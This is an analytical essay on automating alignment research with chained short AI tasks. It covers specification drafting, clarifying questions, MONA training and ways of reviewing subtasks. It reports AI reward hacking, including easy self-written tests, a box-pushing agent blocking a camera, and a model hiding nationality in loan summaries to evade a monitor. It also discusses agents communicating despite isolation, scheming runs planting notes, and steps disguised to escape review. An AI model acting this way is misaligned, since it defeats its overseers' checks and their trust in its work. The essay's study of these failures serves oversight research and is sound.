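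Written context may matter less than people expect. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared 288 runs with and without the guides that developers write for agents working on their code. The guides changed the success rate by at most about 10 percentage points for Claude and 15 for OpenAI's Codex. When agents failed, it was mostly because they couldn't write the fix, and knowing more about the project wouldn't have helped. But a guide contains only what someone thought to write down, so the study is weak evidence about the unwritten knowledge that developers in METR's first trial found their AI tools lacked.

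Some gaps in a specification show up only once work begins. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and planted three to five gaps or contradictions in each. The agent could ask a simulated person about them. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. The researcher's wish for some annoyed users is even harder to discover, because nobody could have told the AI about it before she saw the polite ones.

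### When is checking quicker than writing?

If AI drafts cut each handoff from six minutes to three, the project takes 28 hours with one-hour subtasks instead of 32.5, and the speedup rises from 3.1 to 3.6. In those three minutes she also has to switch attention and file the result, and a draft speeds up neither. If those take two minutes, she has one minute to read each draft.

Now suppose that 5% of the drafts are wrong in a way she misses, and that each mistake takes an hour to discover. That makes 4.5 wrong specifications out of 90, which cost her 4.5 hours. The project is back to 32.5 hours and the whole gain is gone. In general, drafting saves time only if:

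time saved per specification > extra share of wrong specifications × time lost to each

The share is "extra" because she sometimes writes wrong specifications herself. When a draft saves three minutes, the highest extra share she can afford depends heavily on how soon she notices the mistake:

| Time lost to each wrong specification | Extra share at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30% |
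| 1 hour | 5% |
| 4 hours | 1.25% |
| 8 hours | 0.6% |

An hour may be optimistic, because mistakes in a specification can be hard to notice. The researcher can catch the AI failing to follow a good specification by comparing the result with it, but if the specification itself is wrong, the result will still match it and pass its test. For example, if a draft left out the rule against copying benchmark questions, the data could look fine until someone wonders why the final scores are so high.

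AI drafts could save more time on subtasks that are hard to describe. If a handoff takes 30 minutes and drafting halves it, the speedup from one-hour subtasks rises from 1.5 to 2.2. If each mistake takes an hour of her time, drafting still helps as long as it adds fewer than one mistake per four subtasks. But a specification that takes half an hour to write is probably also hard to check. Even perfect specifications that took none of her time would raise the speedup only to 4.3.

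The trade relies on something like Carlsmith's point that a person may recognise a good step she couldn't have thought of. She also has to look carefully, which people don't always do. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined student software projects in which agents wrote most of the specifications. The students' requests for a specification had a median length of 120 words, and one read "you can write the spec". Only 12% of the specifications changed after coding started. The rest may have been good enough, or nobody may have gone back to them.

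Professionals also report extra work. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners of spec-driven development, in which written specifications guide coding agents. Eight of them make tools for it. The practitioners reported that agents behaved more reliably but that planning and review took more effort. They mainly wrote specifications for new features and skipped them for much other work. Careful specifications can therefore add to the human time per subtask unless the drafts are good.

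### AI-written research plans

AI can write specifications for familiar things. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026), a language model wrote a 926-word specification for a coding agent. Claude Code built the agent from it, and that agent then built another from the same specification. But models have many examples of coding agents in their training data, while a research plan has to address a question that nobody has answered yet.

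Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a fairly small model to write research plans. Another model read published papers and turned each one into a research goal and a checklist for grading plans. The first model learned to write plans that scored well on these checklists. For 100 goals, 25 machine-learning experts then compared its plans with those of the untrained version. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time and rated 84% of the checklist items as necessary for a good plan.

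So a model can draft a sensible test of success, at least when it is given the finished paper. That paper shows what turned out to matter, which a researcher won't know when she starts. The plans were decent, averaging 7.9 out of 10, where 8 meant a plan had only minor mistakes but still needed some human insight. But nobody compared them with human plans or carried them out, and the experts found them more complicated than the untrained model's plans.

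Each comparison had a 45-minute time allowance. That is reasonable for the plan of a 100-hour project but far too long for a one-hour subtask. AI planning therefore looks more useful for the whole project, where one careful check covers many hours of work.

Even a careful check can fail. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out an idea for language-model research. Each researcher was randomly assigned an idea from either a human expert or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which. Experts had scored the written ideas beforehand, and other experts scored the finished projects, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

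| Average score, 1–10 | Idea on paper | Finished project |
|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, overall | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Experts rated the AI ideas clearly higher as written proposals, but those ratings fell much more than the ratings of the human ideas once the projects were carried out. The human ideas finished ahead, though with only 43 projects that lead could be due to chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model, and current ones may well have better ideas. But the experiment also tested the experts who read the proposals, and they were far too optimistic about the AI's. This suggests that reading a plan is an unreliable way to decide whether to approve it.

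A plan matters less when software can quickly score the result. Chen and colleagues found that starting from human ideas didn't help their agents, but people had chosen the benchmarks. The agents also stayed close to published work. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on an earlier paper. When the researchers accepted only novel methods, the benchmark scores held up, but the winning sycophancy method did worse in a separate, open-ended audit.

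For a new kind of fault, there may be no benchmark for agents to measure their improvement against. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of the fault into a test. People would still have to notice the fault and find the examples, but they might not have to write the whole test themselves.

### What vague instructions cost

Pu and colleagues tested how missing information affects agents by deleting one or two pieces of it from tasks the agents could otherwise do. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that require software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 completed every original task at least once in three tries. With information missing, it completed 47% of the tasks, and 78% when it could ask a simulated user questions.

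These figures exaggerate the harm from everyday vagueness. The researchers kept only tasks that the model could do with full instructions, and in half of the shortened versions, every trial run had failed without the missing information. On their coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell only from 96% to 79%, probably in part because an agent can work out a lot by reading the code.

Vague wording sometimes did more harm than leaving the information out. When an instruction mentioned "the file" without naming it, agents often made a confident wrong guess. They were more likely to notice that something was missing when the instruction left it out entirely. An AI that fills every part of a specification with something plausible could cause the same problem. The researcher would do better with a draft that leaves a blank where the AI doesn't know what she wants.

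*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on 69 types of task involved in running live software systems. The agents changed the wrong thing mainly because the instruction left the target unclear. Hints about how much damage an action could do had little effect on their behaviour.

### Clarifying questions

An AI could also leave the specification incomplete and ask the user about the rest. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) shortened 500 reports of software problems and made agents question a simulated user who had the full versions. Asking questions raised success rates by up to 74% compared with guessing. It brought Claude Sonnet 4 to 89% of the success rate it had with the full reports. The models rarely asked questions unless prompted to.

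Newer models still had trouble judging when to ask in early 2026. In Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about 91% of the time with full information, but less than 40% when it had to find the gaps and ask about them. On the software tasks, the best model completed only about one in ten. The benchmark is harsh because an agent that misses a single gap fails the whole task. The weakness may be fixable, since training a smaller model to ask better questions improved both its questions and its success rate.

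Every question takes the researcher's time. If each answer takes a minute, three questions use up the three minutes that drafting was supposed to save. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that extra questions often stop helping and can even make results worse. Its specially trained model did as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Telling a model that the user is busy also reduces the number of questions. In 300 runs by Pu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when told the user was waiting to help and 124 when told the user was very busy. With the busy user, it still got about two-thirds of the benefit of asking.

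Questions about the goal have to come early. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents the missing information at fixed points during a task. These are the success rates on MCP-Atlas when the goal was unclear:

| When the agent learned the goal | Tasks completed at least once in three tries |
|---|---|
| At the start | 80% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% |
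| 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 70% | 39% |
| Never | 40% |

Information about which data to use still had some value until about halfway through. The samples had at most 28 cases for each kind of information, so the exact percentages are uncertain. In a separate test on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, but its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

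In the sycophancy project, a one-hour subtask takes the AI three minutes, so the first 10% is over in 18 seconds. A question at that point would interrupt the researcher just after she turned to something else. She would do better to let the AI look through the project's files first and put its questions about the goal in the draft, where she can answer them all at once.

### Anthropic's next-step test

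Writing a specification first requires choosing what to do next. Anthropic reports that Claude can often work out a method once a person supplies the goal. In May 2026, another Claude model judged 76% of Claude's sessions on the most open-ended coding problems successful, up 50 percentage points in six months. But Anthropic says large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose.

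Anthropic's test of what models would do next in real research sessions comes closest to measuring that judgement. At the 129 moments when researchers had gone on a detour, a Claude judge that knew how each session ended preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time. Anthropic then repeated the test at 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

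The selection of moments explains much of the difference. At the first set, the model had to beat a choice that Anthropic already knew was poor, and it still failed to in about a third of cases. At the second set, it had to beat a choice that had worked. How often the model would choose better than the researcher over a whole project also depends on how often she goes wrong, which neither percentage measures. If one moment in ten is a detour, the two figures combine to about 24%. The model would make the better choice half the time only if about two-thirds of her moves were detours. These estimates are rough because Anthropic gives the 20% for its models in general and doesn't say how common detours are.

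The judge's hindsight probably widens the gap between the two figures. The judge had access to the outcome of the researcher's choice, which had led nowhere in the first set and paid off in the second, but nobody carried out the models' proposals. A proposal that sounds good might also have led to a detour, as the AI ideas in Si and colleagues' experiment suggest. A Claude judge might also favour Claude's suggestions. Anthropic ran the second set to check for this, and the low score shows that the judge doesn't always prefer the AI's proposal, though it can't rule out a smaller bias.

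The researcher doesn't have the judge's hindsight when she reads a proposal. If she always replaced her own choice with the model's, she would lose many good choices to avoid a few bad ones. Based on the figures, it seems best for her to ask for a proposal mainly when she already suspects she is on the wrong track, such as when a third training run has failed for no obvious reason.

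## Does the safety case for short tasks survive when software connects them?

Letting software connect the subtasks raised the sycophancy project's speedup from 3.1 to as much as 5.8, because the researcher no longer handled every result. But handling every result had also kept the subtasks separate, since a plan spanning several of them could continue only if she passed it on. If software passes on the results instead, the chain may start to behave like the long-running AI that the short tasks were meant to replace.

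Teams will feel some pressure to let software connect the tasks anyway, because it is faster. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that making superintelligence safe may require a great deal of work very quickly, while humans are slow and scarce.

### Does the chain become one agent?

The best reason to think the safety case survives is that connecting runs doesn't retrain the model. If the model cares only about the reward for its current task, it has no reason to help a later run, whether a person or a program starts that run. The chain is still what Carlsmith calls a succession of distinct agents.

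But Carlsmith grants that turning such agents into a dangerous long-term system may be fairly easy. He cites a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that a powerful planner is one line of code away from being dangerous, because someone only has to add a command that carries out its plans. Carlsmith replies that the wrong command can make lots of things dangerous, and that a system people could misuse doesn't raise all the same worries as one with dangerous aims of its own. That seems right, but teams are deliberately adding scaffolds, which are more or less the command Yudkowsky had in mind.

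Scaffolds weaken the separation between runs. Each run reads notes from earlier runs, so a run with aims beyond its own task could leave instructions that a later run follows without knowing their purpose. A coordinating model also needs to see the whole project to divide it into tasks. If developers train that model on how projects turn out, they are training a long-horizon AI, even if all the other runs get one-hour tasks. Runs may also fail to stay separate when people intend them to. METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another in July.

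A chain can misbehave without any hidden plan. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks set in an AI consultancy and an AI software company. The teams were better at achieving business goals but worse at following ethical rules. Agents working on a narrow piece overlooked the ethical limits on the whole job, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. In the sycophancy project, an agent that only formats medical dialogues may not know that the team promised not to use real patients' records.

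Dividing work into short tasks for safety seems to cause part of the problem. However, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that no study of this kind has established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. Working together may have exposed faults that were already there.

The argument that the safety case survives therefore depends on how developers trained the model. If they trained it on long projects, the main protection was the researcher's regular checks, which the software removes.

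### MONA: training one step at a time

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its actions. It usually reinforces an action partly for the rewards that follow it, so a model can learn to take a step now that lets it cheat later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward for a strategy its designers wouldn't want, through several steps that only work together.

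MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a training method from Google DeepMind that removes the incentive. It changes what the model learns to maximise at each step:

- **Ordinary training:** the reward for this step, plus the expected rewards for all later steps.
- **MONA:** the reward for this step, plus an overseer's approval of it.

The overseer, a person or another model, predicts how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. Approval has to depend only on this prediction, not on what happens afterwards. For example, a run that writes test questions for the sycophancy project would get approval if the questions looked like a fair test. It would get no extra approval if the finished model later scored well on them, so there would be no incentive to make them easy.

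Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three small experiments. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It got credit for tests that were correct, even if they checked very little. With ordinary training, it learned to write very easy tests and poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on tests it hadn't written.

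The second experiment is the most relevant to shared notes. The model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model made almost perfect decisions, though a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in the summaries. The model had learned to encode nationality in their tone, for example by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model got about 70% of decisions right, close to the best possible without using nationality.

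Ordinary training across two steps taught a model to pass itself a hidden message, and training each step separately prevented this. For a team that runs a scaffold, this is some evidence that how the model is trained matters more than whether the scaffold uses notes. But the result covers only two steps, while the sycophancy project has 90 subtasks.

The third experiment had many steps but was much simpler. A program moved boxes around a small grid and was supposed to push one into a hole. A camera ended the round as soon as it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the program learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice. With MONA, it pushed in one box as intended.

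MONA's protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In a variation of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval of each summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made from it, and the model again hid the applicant's nationality in its summaries. This is a problem for automated research, where agents have done best when software could score their results quickly. A team can still use such scores to choose between methods, but also using them to reward the earlier steps would bring back the incentive that MONA removes.

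### What MONA costs, and whether it works

A model trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way, because it isn't trained to maximise the total. It will also miss excellent strategies that make no sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the program AlphaGo's 37th move in a 2016 game of Go, which surprised top players because it looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. They thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and did not recommend it for them.

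MONA can still produce a model that is better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval reflects how well an expert would do from that point on, a perfectly trained MONA model does at least as well as the expert. David Lindner, who worked on MONA, said in an interview with Filan (2025) that he often recognises great research proposals he would never have come up with. He expects that an AI trained on such judgements could become a better researcher than he is.

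Lindner also said that producing the approval is expensive. But people would provide it during training and wouldn't have to repeat it for every project. If the training worked, software could then connect the runs without giving the model a reason to plan across them. That would ease the conflict between speed and separation more than any change to the scaffold.

MONA may not work so well when software connects short tasks. Lindner agreed with Filan that it mainly addresses bad behaviour that training rewards, and a scheming AI might have picked up its aims in some other way. In a post about MONA, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say that such an AI might choose a single step that commits its "future selves" to its goals. Training wouldn't encourage this, but it might not prevent it. In a scaffold, the step could be as small as adding a line to the shared notes.

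The overseer may also approve a step because she misjudges where it will lead. Filan raised an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI is writing a book and the overseer approves the first paragraph because she expects the book to sell well. She doesn't realise that it will sell because it is good propaganda for AI. Lindner accepted that a model could in theory earn approval this way, but thought it unlikely to learn how, because the early steps of a bad plan usually look strange to people.

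Filan's own example is harder to dismiss. In it, the AI proposes handing part of the job to a program, a company or another person. The overseer can see that the helper will do what it was told, but not how. If she approves because she expects a good result, she is rewarding the outcome again. Lindner agreed that designers have to avoid this and said he had no general answer. A coordinating model constantly delegates work like this, so MONA may be hardest to apply to the coordinating model, where it is most needed.

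Later evidence is limited. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) revisits the box-pushing experiment and replaces its perfect approval with approval from simple models that had to learn what good behaviour looks like.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (original data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval (original data) | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

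The last row is weak evidence of safety, because a program that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each version once. More training might have produced a program that was useful, or one that cheated. The experiment mainly shows that nobody can assume the approval will be good. Lindner said in 2025 that he most wanted to see tests in realistic settings, which his team had hoped for but not achieved.

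### Three ways to review less

Without a model that has reliably short-term aims, a team could still have a person oversee part of the work. Suppose software runs the 90 one-hour subtasks and the researcher spends two hours approving the overall plan. She then spends 12 minutes on each subtask she reviews, half understanding the context and half checking the work. She still does 10 hours of work herself and waits 4.5 hours for the AI. As before, the numbers are invented and assume that nothing fails.

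| What she reviews | Total hours | Speedup | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every subtask | 32.5 | 3.1 | A person stands between all the runs |
| Only the plan | 16.5 | 6.1 | The project's goal and methods |
| The plan and a random tenth of subtasks | 18.3 | 5.5 | Against common faults |
| The plan and 15 subtasks with lasting effects | 19.5 | 5.1 | Against harm that is hard to undo |

**Approving only the plan** takes the least of her time, but it means no one reviews the work between one run and the next. It also depends on her judging a plan well on paper, which experts did badly in Si and colleagues' experiment. Agents can still depart from an approved plan. One of Kirgis and colleagues' agents dropped most of the exploration it had planned.

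**Reviewing a random sample** gives her an unbiased estimate of how often things go wrong, provided the AI can't predict which subtasks she will pick. If ten of the 90 subtasks contain the same kind of error, her sample has about a 67% chance of including at least one of them. A single act of sabotage has a 10% chance of being in the sample, and she still has to notice it. Sampling therefore works much better against carelessness than against scheming. It also lets the agents keep working while she reads, though they may build on a bad result in the meantime.

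**Reviewing steps with lasting effects** is closest to Lindner's advice on MONA. He would choose the largest step in which the AI can't do catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people can't recover from. In the sycophancy project, the researcher might review any change to the test questions, the scoring program or the shared notes, and anything that deletes data or sends it outside the team. The researcher should also review any final judgement that a model is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* treats such an assessment as the end product of automated alignment research, and a wrong one could lead people to trust a dangerous AI.

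These reviews have to happen before the work continues, so any delay can lengthen the project. If a colleague had to approve the 15 steps and took two hours each time, the waits could add 30 hours and cut the speedup from 5.1 to 2.0. The project also takes longer as more steps need review. If half of the subtasks had lasting effects, it would take 25.5 hours even without delays, a speedup of 3.9.

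Someone also has to know which steps belong on the list. Farquhar and colleagues warn that limiting an AI to low-risk actions works mainly in settings that people understand well, because the real world usually has many ways to reach the same result. A file of training data looks harmless, but it shapes every model trained on it. If an AI decides which steps need review, another AI can avoid review just by making its step look routine.

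Of the three, reviewing lasting effects gives the most protection against scheming for the time it takes, and a small random sample of the other subtasks can catch some of what it misses. Checking a tenth of those 75 subtasks would add about an hour and a half, for a total of 21 hours and a speedup of 4.8. If one of these supposedly harmless subtasks turns out to have changed something important, the researcher learns that her list is too short.
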